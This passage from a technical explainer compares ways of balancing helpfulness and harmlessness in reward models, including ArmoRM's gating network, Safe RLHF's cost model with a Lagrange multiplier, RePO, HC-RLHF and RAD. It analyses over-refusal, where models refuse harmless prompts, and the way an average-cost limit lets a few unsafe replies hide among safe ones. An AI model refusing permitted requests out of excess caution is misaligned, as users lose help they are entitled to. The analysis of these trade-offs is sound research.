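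The scale $b$ is necessary because two rewards built this way rarely differ by more than 1. Without it, even a difference of 1 would give only a 73 percent probability that people prefer the reply with the higher reward. With $b$ at its starting value of 100, a difference of 0.02 already gives 88 percent.

For each pair, increasing $z_i$ changes the chosen reply's total lead $\Delta$ at the rate $g_i(\Delta_i-\Delta)$, where $\Delta_i$ is its lead on score $i$. Training therefore moves weight toward scores on which the chosen reply's lead is larger than its total lead. If annotators mostly chose refusals on dangerous prompts, safety will be one of these scores for those prompts, and the gate will raise its weight on prompts with similar features.

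Training the gate takes far more data than fitting twenty weights. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 6.3 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained it on ten preference datasets with close to a million pairs in total. Training still needs only one GPU, because the backbone and the 19 scores don't change.

### Taking verbosity out of the scores

Most of the 19 scores tend to rise with verbosity. Since the gate can't assign negative weights, it couldn't cancel this tendency, and long replies would have an advantage on every prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract some of the verbosity score from each of the others before the gate combines them:

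$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}},\qquad \text{with }\lambda_i\text{ such that }\operatorname{Corr}\big(r_i',\,r_{\text{verbosity}}\big)=0$$

Wang and colleagues choose $\lambda_i$ using Spearman's rank correlation, measured on UltraFeedback. With Pearson correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be the correlation between score $i$ and the verbosity score times the ratio of their standard deviations. A score that correlates at 0.6 with verbosity and has the same standard deviation would then have a $\lambda_i$ of 0.6.

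A statistical rule sets the size of the correction, but people decided that verbosity was the bias to remove. The correction may also unfairly lower the score of a longer answer that is better because it covers more. It removes the link with verbosity on average across UltraFeedback, so the link could remain on other kinds of prompts.

A small test suggests that the correction works but leaves other biases in place. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the inside of reward models, Nadaf (2026) scored pairs of replies with the same content but different presentation. Length had almost no effect on ArmoRM's reward, with an effect size of −0.02 standard deviations, compared with +2.40 for a confident tone and +0.91 for added formatting. With only two or three pairs per test, these results indicate at most the direction of each effect.

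### Two requests, two sets of weights

The two conflicting requests from the earlier example show what a gate can do. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two scores and no verbosity correction. Under the written policy, the model should answer the first request and refuse the second.

| Request | Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | R with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | R with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
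|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning products | Full answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Cleaning products | Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Forbidden request | Full answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Forbidden request | Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Equal weights rank the replies to the cleaning question correctly but favor answering the forbidden request. Raising the safety weight to 0.8 and lowering the other to 0.2 corrects the ranking for the forbidden request but makes the ranking for the cleaning question wrong. No fixed weight works for both prompts, because the cleaning question needs a safety weight below 0.67 and the forbidden request needs one above 0.73. A gate that sets the safety weight to 0.5 for the cleaning question and 0.8 for the forbidden request ranks both pairs correctly.

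Suppose training starts from equal weights on both prompts. On the forbidden request, the refusal leads by 0.3 on safety but trails by 0.8 on helpfulness and by 0.25 in total. The update raises the safety weight for that prompt because the refusal's margin on safety (0.3) is greater than its margin in the total (−0.25).

This only works if the gate distinguishes the two prompts. A forbidden request that looks like a harmless one will get the weights for harmless requests. The gate also sets the weights without using the reply. If it gives safety a weight of 0.02 on a maths question, a reply that solves the problem and then adds something dangerous loses at most 0.02. A slightly higher correctness score could make up for that. Llama 2's switch guarded against this by applying a threshold to the reply's safety score.

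### Benchmark results in 2024 and since

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, a public set of reply pairs in which one reply is known to be better. The numbers are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, except for the overall score, which is a weighted average that includes some older test sets.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
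| ArmoRM, 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Its Bradley-Terry backbone, 8B | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

In 2024 this was an excellent result for a small model. Safety improved by 4.4 points over the backbone, while hard chat and reasoning improved by about 11 points each. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate, because ArmoRM was also trained on detailed ratings that weren't used to train its backbone, and the table doesn't include a version that combines the same 19 scores with fixed weights.

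The benchmark has since lost most of its value for comparing strong models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the benchmark contains artifacts that bias the results and leaves the best reward models little room to improve. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor in which a reward model has to find the one correct reply among four, and models score about 20 points lower on it. Results on the two versions agreed more closely for models that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves than for models from other developers, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

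The model with the highest overall score in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, outputs a single score. It gets 84.1 overall and 96.7 on safety. ArmoRM isn't among the top 21 models listed, the lowest of which scores 72.5. A later multi-attribute model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, gets 76.7 overall and 95.8 on safety. Of two single-score Skywork models of the same size and family, one gets 75.8 overall and 94.2 on safety, and the other gets 75.3 and 96.9, so having several attributes makes no clear difference in this comparison.

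Training data may matter more. When Malik and colleagues trained the same 8B Llama model on two preference datasets, its safety accuracy was 86.7 percent with one and 92.0 percent with the other.

ArmoRM remains popular. In July 2026, it was one of the two most-downloaded dedicated reward models among those that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). It scored the safe reply higher in 84.8 percent of 1,183 pairs of safe and unsafe replies, compared with 92.2 percent for an older single-score Skywork model of the same size. Only one of the five models they studied closely did worse than ArmoRM.

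Weak attribute scores can also limit the combined reward, because a gate only sets the weights and cannot correct the scores themselves. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that a baseline with weak attribute scores did worse than an ordinary single-score model at picking the best of several replies. The paper instead trains attribute scores and a single overall score together, on shared features.

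### Choosing five rules for each comparison

ArmoRM has only one safety score, so its gate has little to choose between on safety. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a hundred safety rules and uses a model to select five of them for each pair of replies.

The researchers had GPT-4 write 400 rules, using sources such as an existing list of harm categories and a White House executive order on AI. Many overlapped, so the researchers cut the list to 100 with a determinantal point process, which picks a subset with probability proportional to the determinant of the matrix of similarities between its rules. This makes it unlikely to keep two rules that are nearly the same. For two rules with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is 0.99 if $s$ is 0.1 and 0.19 if $s$ is 0.9.

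Llama 3 70B then judged whether each reply followed each rule, with "irrelevant" as a third option besides yes and no. The rating $\psi_i$ is the probability of yes minus the probability of no. For replies $y_A$ and $y_B$ to prompt $x$, the method picks the five rules $u_i$ with the largest values of

$$\big|\psi_i(x,y_A)-\psi_i(x,y_B)\big|+\gamma\,\operatorname{sim}(x,u_i)$$

The first term is the discrepancy, or how differently the two replies do on the rule. The second favors rules whose text is similar to the prompt, and $\gamma$, set to 2, controls its influence. Rating two replies on 100 rules takes 200 judgments, so Li and colleagues trained a 3B model, the Rule Adapter, to predict the five rules directly, which reduces the number to ten. They label the reply with the higher average rating on the five rules as preferred, and train an ordinary 8B reward model on 1,000 of these pairs.

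In effect, each rule gets a weight of either one fifth or zero. Unlike ArmoRM's gate, the selector takes both the prompt and the replies as input, and its training target is the size of the gap between a language model's ratings rather than human preferences.

Li and colleagues justify that target with a theorem that the rules with the largest gaps carry the most information about the true preference. The proof assumes that a rule's vote becomes more informative as its gap grows, and that the rules err independently. The paper's examples make both assumptions look doubtful. In one, a user asks for replies in the style of Chandler, the sarcastic character from the sitcom *Friends*. The largest gaps are on rules about rudeness, judgmental language and politeness, so the method ranks the polite reply above the sarcastic one. In another example, about a social media handbook for the armed forces,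 three of the five selected rules concern privacy, so their errors are probably not independent.

The resulting reward model scored 95.1 on RewardBench's safety section, compared with 92.7 for the Skywork model it started from, and took first place on the leaderboard in January 2025. It ranked 18 more of the 740 pairs correctly. It gained 19 pairs on Do Not Answer questions, which a model should refuse, but lost eight on XSTest prompts that a model should answer, where accuracy fell from 96.4 to 93.2 percent. The higher safety score came with a shift toward refusal. The paper reports that the overall RewardBench score, which includes chat and reasoning, fell from 93.3 to 91.9, although the new model's four category scores average 92.5.

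Selecting rules gave a higher safety score than averaging all 100 (93.9) or having GPT-4 label the pairs directly (93.4). These leads are fragile, though. Li and colleagues compared settings on the same benchmark, and the average was 94.9 with five rules but 93.9 with either three or ten. One point is about seven pairs, so this isolated peak may be partly luck.

They also relabelled a well-known set of human comparisons from Anthropic. With 5,000 pairs, the safety score was 93.7 with the new labels and 91.2 with the human ones, but accuracy on prompts that a model should answer was lower with the new labels, at 89.6 percent compared with 94.0. They then used the reward model to train two small Llama models by reinforcement learning. Scores on SafetyBench rose from 54.2 to 56.8 for the 1B model and from 76.7 to 77.4 for the 3B one. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so it can't measure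 whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests.

### Whether anyone can read the weights

Wang and colleagues wanted a reward model that people could inspect. If 60 percent of a reward came from length and 40 percent from helpfulness, for example, a person could notice the bias and correct it. ArmoRM partly achieves this. Unlike a single-score model, it allows the difference in reward between any two replies to a prompt to be split exactly into 19 terms, each a weight times a difference in scores. The largest terms show which attributes decided the comparison.

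The weights by themselves are harder to interpret. Written out with the verbosity correction, the reward is

$$R=\sum_i g_i\,r_i-\Big(\sum_i g_i\,\lambda_i\Big)\,r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Verbosity thus has an additional weight, usually negative, that isn't in the gate's output. If the two helpfulness scores always agreed, weights of 0.3 and 0 would give the same reward as 0.15 and 0.15, so a zero weight on one of them wouldn't mean that helpfulness didn't count. Safety can also affect the reward through other scores, for instance if raters gave unsafe replies low marks for overall quality.

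The attributes overlap considerably. Nadaf compared the directions in ArmoRM's internal features that correspond to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and found cosine similarities from 0.341 to 0.954, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) also finds that some attributes may be redundant, while others conflict. Its method splits preferences into principal components, which don't overlap by construction, but someone has to work out what each component measures before naming it.

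ArmoRM also has no single list of weights. Nadaf's tools are designed to find one direction along which a model's reward rises, but in ArmoRM that direction changes with every prompt. Nadaf therefore used the average of the 19 score directions and left the gate out. Any figure for how much safety counts in ArmoRM depends on the set of prompts used to calculate it.

Knowing the weights doesn't explain the scores either. Nadaf measured how much each of the model's 64 internal components contributed to the reward, then replaced each component's activity with its activity on the other reply in the pair to see how much the reward changed. In ArmoRM, the two rankings of components were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.027. This result comes from only three pairs of replies and doesn't test the gate itself, but it suggests that adding up contributions is a poor way to explain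 why a reply got its safety score.

I would trust the breakdown of a particular comparison more than any general claim about ArmoRM's priorities.

### Whose preferences the gate learns

The Bradley-Terry loss trains the gate to match the annotators' rankings. If annotators preferred replies with a US suicide hotline for users everywhere, as some of OpenAI's did, the gate would shift weight toward the scores that were higher for such replies. With a written policy, developers can at least state that this is wrong. Some of the rankings also come from a model. UltraFeedback, which has 340,000 pairs and is the largest of ArmoRM's ten preference datasets, consists of GPT-4's judgments.

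Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a bias of this kind in ArmoRM. It scored gender-stereotypical continuations of a text higher than anti-stereotypical ones in about two thirds of 242 pairs, the strongest such preference among the five models they studied closely. But it showed almost no preference on WinoGender, which changes only the pronouns in a sentence, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

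The gate probably didn't cause this bias. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider comparison, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite, which suggests that the bias comes from the preference data or the underlying language models. But the gate can't easily fix it, because none of the 19 scores it weights measures stereotyping separately. Designers would have to add such a score, or remove the bias from the existing scores as Wang and colleagues did with verbosity.

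## Setting a limit on harm and letting training find the weight

In constrained methods, a designer first sets a limit on how much harm is acceptable overall. Training then searches for the most helpful model within that limit, adjusting the weight on harm as it goes. The annotators whose choices train a gating network don't have to make this decision about harm, and neither do the designers who rank replies for a rule-based reward.

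A limit is easier to state and defend than a weight. A designer who gives harmlessness a weight of 1.5 is willing to give up 1.5 points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness, but would find it hard to explain why the weight shouldn't be 1 or 2. A hospital would struggle to name such an exchange rate, but it can easily say that it tolerates less harm than a general chat service does. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) add in *Safe RLHF* that developers who set weights by hand have to readjust them for each new application.

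A limit on harm also survives a change in the scale of the helpfulness scores. In the malware example, hand-set weights stopped working when a new reward model expressed the same preferences at twice the scale. Doubling every helpfulness score doesn't change which of the permitted models is the most helpful, so training arrives at the same model with a weight on harm that is twice as large. (The designer would have to double the KL penalty too.)

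The drawback is that training doesn't penalize harm below the limit. Where allowing more harm would increase helpfulness, the best permitted model will be as harmful as the limit allows. A model that refuses every request will usually meet the limit too, and only the helpfulness score discourages this.

### Separate judgments of help and harm

Most later work builds on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues developed at Peking University. Annotators first label each reply as safe or unsafe. A reply counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. The annotators then rank the replies to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, without deciding which matters more.

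Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0 percent of helpfulness rankings and 66.5 percent of safety rankings when they ranked the two separately, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference. They also agreed more often with the researchers, who checked a tenth of the work. The separate questions may not explain the whole difference, because agreement was several points lower in the earlier BeaverTails project, which used the same scheme. Annotator training and selection probably mattered too. Dai and colleagues kept 70 of about 200 candidates after a test.

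### A cost model with a border at zero

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, $C$, which gives more harmful replies higher scores. Setting a limit on harm requires a scale with a meaningful zero, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide one.

Dai and colleagues solve this by imagining a reply that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. They treat an "unsafe" label as a comparison in which the labelled reply was more harmful than the borderline one, and a "safe" label as the opposite. Nobody has to write the borderline reply, since only its score enters the formula. If $y_h$ is the more harmful of two replies and $y_s$ the less harmful, the loss for the pair is

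$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_s)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_s\,C(x,y_s)\big)$$

Here $s_h$ and $s_s$ are the labels of the two replies, $+1$ for unsafe and $-1$ for safe. The rankings order the replies, and the labels push the scores of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it.

In the first round of training, the cost model put 95.6 percent of test replies on the correct side of zero. Accuracy was about 85 percent in the next two rounds, after researchers had added prompts designed to defeat the model. The rankings were useful as well as the labels. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, training reduced harm much less.

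### From the limit to a weight

Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead:

$$\text{maximise}\;\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le b$$

The designer chooses the limit $b$. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a separate constraint:

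$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]-b\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed $\lambda$, the model $\pi$ is trained on an ordinary weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and $-\lambda$ on cost. If average cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the minimisation raises $\lambda$. If average cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative and the minimisation lowers $\lambda$. At the ideal solution, either average cost equals the limit or $\lambda$ is zero, and a $\lambda$ of zero means that the limit did not affect the solution.

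In practice, the algorithm alternates between training the model on the current weighted reward and updating the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar{C}_k-b\big)$$

$\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Updating $\ln\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive. The extra factor $\lambda_k$ appears because the update follows the slope with respect to $\ln\lambda$ rather than $\lambda$.

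Dai and colleagues also divide the combined training signal by $1+\lambda$, so the actual weights are $1/(1+\lambda)$ on helpfulness and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on harm, which add up to 1. They split the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, so its overall strength stays the same for any $\lambda$. Without such scaling, raising $\lambda$ would weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

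### Three updates by hand

The third round of Safe RLHF started with $\lambda=1$, a step size of 0.04 and a limit of −3. Suppose that average cost is 2 at the first update, −1 at the second and −5 at the third:

| Update | Average cost | Distance from the limit | Change in ln λ | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 above | +0.200 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 above | +0.098 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
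| 3 | −5 | 2 below | −0.108 | 1.35 | 1.21 |

Harm has already fallen by the second update, but the weight keeps rising because average harm is still above the limit. The weight falls only when the model meets the limit.

A small change in the weight can reverse a ranking. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness reward of 4 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda=1$, the answer scores higher, 2.0 to 1.5. After the first update, the refusal scores higher, 1.72 to 1.56. The order flips at a $\lambda$ of about 1.17, and $\lambda$ is still above that after the third update, so the refusal still ranks first.

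The weight also changes more slowly when $\lambda$ is small. At $\lambda=1$, an average cost 5 points above the limit raises the weight by 22 percent in one step, but at $\lambda=0.1$ the same excess raises it by only 2 percent. If the model has been well within the limit for a long time and then starts to produce harmful replies, the weight will take a while to rise again.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

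Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an early open model that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. They ran the procedure three times, with fresh replies, annotations, reward models and cost models in each round. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts to attack the current model and added the successful ones to the training set. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

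On the team's own evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca's replies harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round. Human evaluators also compared the models' replies in pairs, and these comparisons were used to compute Elo ratings. The final model rated 364 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

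Alpaca left a lot of room for improvement, and the result depended on three rounds of new data as well as the multiplier. Two comparisons isolate the method's effect a little better. When Dai and colleagues trained on single overall preferences for the same first-round replies, helpfulness improved, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Adjusting the weight during training also worked better than using seven fixed weights.

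Later results on newer models are mixed. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue that Safe RLHF overemphasizes harmlessness and makes models overly cautious. They reran it on three base models and compared it with four other methods, including their own, which adds up differences between the parameters of separately trained models. On Mistral-7B, GPT-4o rated Safe RLHF's replies 3.4 for helpfulness, while the other methods scored between 4.7 and 5.0. But on Llama 3.1 8B, Safe RLHF had the second-highest rating for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Over-caution is a risk of the method, but it seems to depend on the base model and the training settings.

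The designer still has to choose the harm categories, the limit, the starting weight and the step size. The limit can be hard to interpret. A cost of zero has a clear meaning, and a cost of −3 for one reply means the cost model gives that reply about a 95 percent chance of being safe. But a designer can't tell from an average cost of −3 what share of replies are unsafe.

### What an average can hide

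Suppose a model gives five replies, one with a harm score of 4 and four with a harm score of −1. The four safe replies offset the harmful one, so the average is zero and the model meets a limit of zero, even though one reply in five is clearly unsafe.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer, because the multiplier update lowers the weight on harm once the average is low enough, regardless of how many replies are unsafe.

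The costs of a real model's replies can vary widely. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) reports a model that met a limit of zero with an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70. If the costs roughly followed a normal distribution, nearly half of the replies were on the unsafe side of the limit. The paper describes this model as the best choice for that limit, which is correct under the constraint. But the constraint limits only the average cost, so a model can meet it and still give many unsafe replies.

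A stricter limit is only a partial remedy, because training can meet it by making safe replies even more cautious while leaving the harmful ones unchanged.

### Penalizing every unsafe reply

Peng and colleagues replace the cost in the penalty with its positive part:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\,\max(0,\,C(x,y))\big]$$

In the example with five replies, the positive parts are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.8 instead of zero, so the penalty still applies. A refusal with a cost of −10 also gets no more credit for safety than a useful answer with a cost of −1, which removes one incentive to be overcautious.

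During training, the algorithm rewards every reply in a batch for its helpfulness and penalizes only the unsafe ones. After each batch, it adds a multiple of the average positive cost to the weight $\lambda$, up to a maximum that the designer sets, so the weight never falls.

Peng and colleagues compared this method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
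|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought Llama's average cost almost 7 points below zero, yet the same cost model still rated nearly a quarter of the replies unsafe. RePO has much less of this problem. The cost model also provided the training signal, so GPT-4's judgments, mostly on other prompts, are better evidence of the improvement. GPT-4 favors RePO by more than 20 points in both cases, but it rates a far smaller share of replies safe than the cost model does.

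The constraint is meant to hold for every reply, but the algorithm does not guarantee that it will. A model that writes varied replies will almost always produce a few with a positive cost, including some safe replies that the cost model misjudges. Each one raises $\lambda$, and nothing lowers it. In a long enough run, $\lambda$ would probably reach the designer's maximum and stay there, and it would then be a hand-set weight on unsafe replies.

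### A margin for chance

Even an average limit is only as reliable as the sample behind it. Safe RLHF estimates average cost from recent training replies, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by setting some prompts aside for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

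$$\bar{C}+K\,S\le b$$

$S$ is the standard deviation of the costs, and $K$ grows with the confidence the designer demands and shrinks as the number of samples grows. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit as before. The algorithm then scores the finished model on the reserved prompts and computes an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

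Suppose the test uses 4,000 prompts, the costs have a standard deviation of 12, and the designer wants 90 percent confidence. The upper bound is then the measured average plus about $1.28\times 12/\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.24. To pass a limit of zero, a model needs a measured average of −0.24 or lower. With 100 prompts, it would need about −1.5 or lower.

In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10 percent, Chittepu and colleagues never got a model that broke the harm limit. All 30 candidates passed the final test, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training works but not how well the test catches a bad model. In a separate comparison with only one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

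HC-RLHF also seemed to produce better replies than Safe RLHF. GPT-4 compared two versions of Llama 3.2 3B on 100 prompts and preferred HC-RLHF's reply for harmlessness in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF's reply in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, so four safe replies can still offset a harmful one, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. It also depends on the accuracy of the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on rankings alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point at the border between safe and unsafe. The test can establish with high confidence that average cost is below zero, but a cost below zero may not mean that a reply is safe.

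Designers have to pick a confidence level as well as the limit. The confidence level is fairly natural to choose, but the method also includes two factors that widen the training margin. Chittepu and colleagues set these to 4 and 2 because those values balanced safety and helpfulness well in experiments.

### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the moving multiplier itself, which they consider unstable and laborious to tune. They use a fixed weight and apply it only while the average cost exceeds the limit:

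$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]-b\big)$$

If $\lambda$ is large enough, the best model under this formula can exceed the limit only slightly. For rewards between 0 and 10, a weight of 100 keeps the excess below 0.1, because the penalty for a larger excess would be more than 10 points, which no gain in helpfulness could offset. However, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight, which they chose by trying several values. The designer therefore still picks a weight by hand, though it has no effect when the model meets the limit.

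This penalty applies the maximum to the average, whereas RePO applies it to each reply. For the five costs in the earlier example, the penalty would be zero. Pandit and colleagues accept this, arguing that constraining every possible reply would make the optimisation brittle.

Their cost model does more to prevent safe replies from offsetting harmful ones. It is a classifier trained on 2,500 prompts and replies labeled safe or unsafe, and its scores run from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. A safe reply can't have a negative cost that cancels out the cost of a harmful one. With a limit of 0.05, at most a tenth of replies could have a cost above 0.5. A limit on this scale is also easier to understand, because it is close to a limit on the share of unsafe replies if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

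One of Pandit and colleagues' two complaints about the older cost model is that rankings can push a safe reply's cost above zero just because the reply is slightly worse than other safe replies. They point out that $k$ replies yield $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels as $k$ grows. This holds if each label counts once. But in Dai and colleagues' loss, every comparison comes with two label terms, so the label terms grow as fast as the comparisons and the argument does not apply.

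The other complaint, that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words, has better support. One user asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the reply was that this takes a lockpick and the character should call a locksmith. The old cost model scored the reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe, and the new one scored it 0.05. Among 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF model, the old cost model accepted only 94 as safe. The new one accepted 786, and experts agreed with 714 of those. The old model's low acceptance rate is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results, where a released Safe RLHF cost model accepted over 90 percent of replies from a Safe RLHF model. The prompts differed, and the researchers may have scaled or thresholded the scores differently.

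Human evaluators compared replies to 1,172 prompts and found Certifiable Safe RLHF's more harmless in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455. They found Certifiable Safe RLHF's more helpful in 602 cases and Safe RLHF's in 503. The main experiment changed both the penalty and the cost model, so these results do not show that a fixed penalty beats a Lagrange multiplier. The cost model is also strict, because its designers labelled any content that could help someone do harm as unsafe, regardless of the user's intent.

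### Limits on the whole distribution

An average is one number, while a designer may care mostly about the worst replies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the full range of the trained model's costs with that of its starting model. Their method, RAD, sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. If $Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$, with 0 as the lowest and 1 as the highest, the requirement is

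$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The designer chooses the required improvement $\kappa$ and the weighting $w$, which determines how much each part of the range counts. A Lagrange multiplier again enforces the requirement. Five sorted costs show why the weighting matters:

| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
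| Starting model | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Trained model | −10 | −8 | −6 | 1 | 7 |
| Improvement that counts | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

With equal weights, the improvement is 4.4 and the trained model satisfies a $\kappa$ of 4, even though its worst reply became more harmful. The formula counts only improvements, so safe replies can still compensate for unsafe ones. If all the weight is on the worst fifth, the improvement is zero and the model does not satisfy $\kappa$.

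Chittepu and colleagues prove that the requirement guarantees an improvement of at least $\kappa$ in the weighted cost, provided costs don't get worse at any position that carries weight. They expect this worsening to nearly disappear by the end of training, but the example shows that the requirement itself doesn't rule it out.

They tested several weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, with three runs each. According to the cost model, 55 percent of the starting model's replies were safe. Safe RLHF under a matching limit raised this to 93 percent, and RAD with equal weights raised it to 92 percent, so comparing whole distributions brought no benefit by itself. A weighting that counts only the worst replies, known as conditional value at risk, reached 97 percent but made the replies less helpful than Safe RLHF's. An exponential weighting, which emphasizes bad replies without ignoring the others, reached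 96 percent with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF.

The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the exponential version's reply less harmful in 28 percent of cases and Safe RLHF's in 20 percent, and the rest were ties. With equal weights, RAD lost slightly more often than it won.

RAD lets a designer express preferences that can't be expressed with an average, such as special concern for the worst 5 percent of replies. But $\kappa$ is measured in the cost model's units, and the requirement is relative to the starting model, so the same $\kappa$ is easier to reach from a harmful starting model than from a safe one and permits a worse result.

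### Finding the weight without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, so some methods keep the limit but train without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For a given $\lambda$, they use $R-\lambda C$ to decide which reply in each pair is preferred, then train on the relabelled pairs. They estimate the average $C$ of the resulting model's replies and adjust $\lambda$ according to how far that average is from the limit.

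Ordinary DPO gave an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45. A $\lambda$ of 0.4 gave a reward of 4.26 and a cost of −0.58, while a $\lambda$ of 1 gave 2.90 and −9.47. The first-round Safe RLHF model had a reward of 0.39 and a cost of −11.64, but it started from Alpaca-7B and the others from Llama 2 7B, so some of the difference in reward may come from the base models. Another variant, SACPO, applies DPO for helpfulness and safety one after the other, with the balance between them set by hand. In Peng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 3B, SACPO gave an average cost of 4.12, well above zero.

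It is also possible to leave the model's parameters alone and apply the limit when it answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, introduced this approach, called LARA, in July 2026. For a fixed $\lambda$, the ideal solution to the constrained problem with a KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

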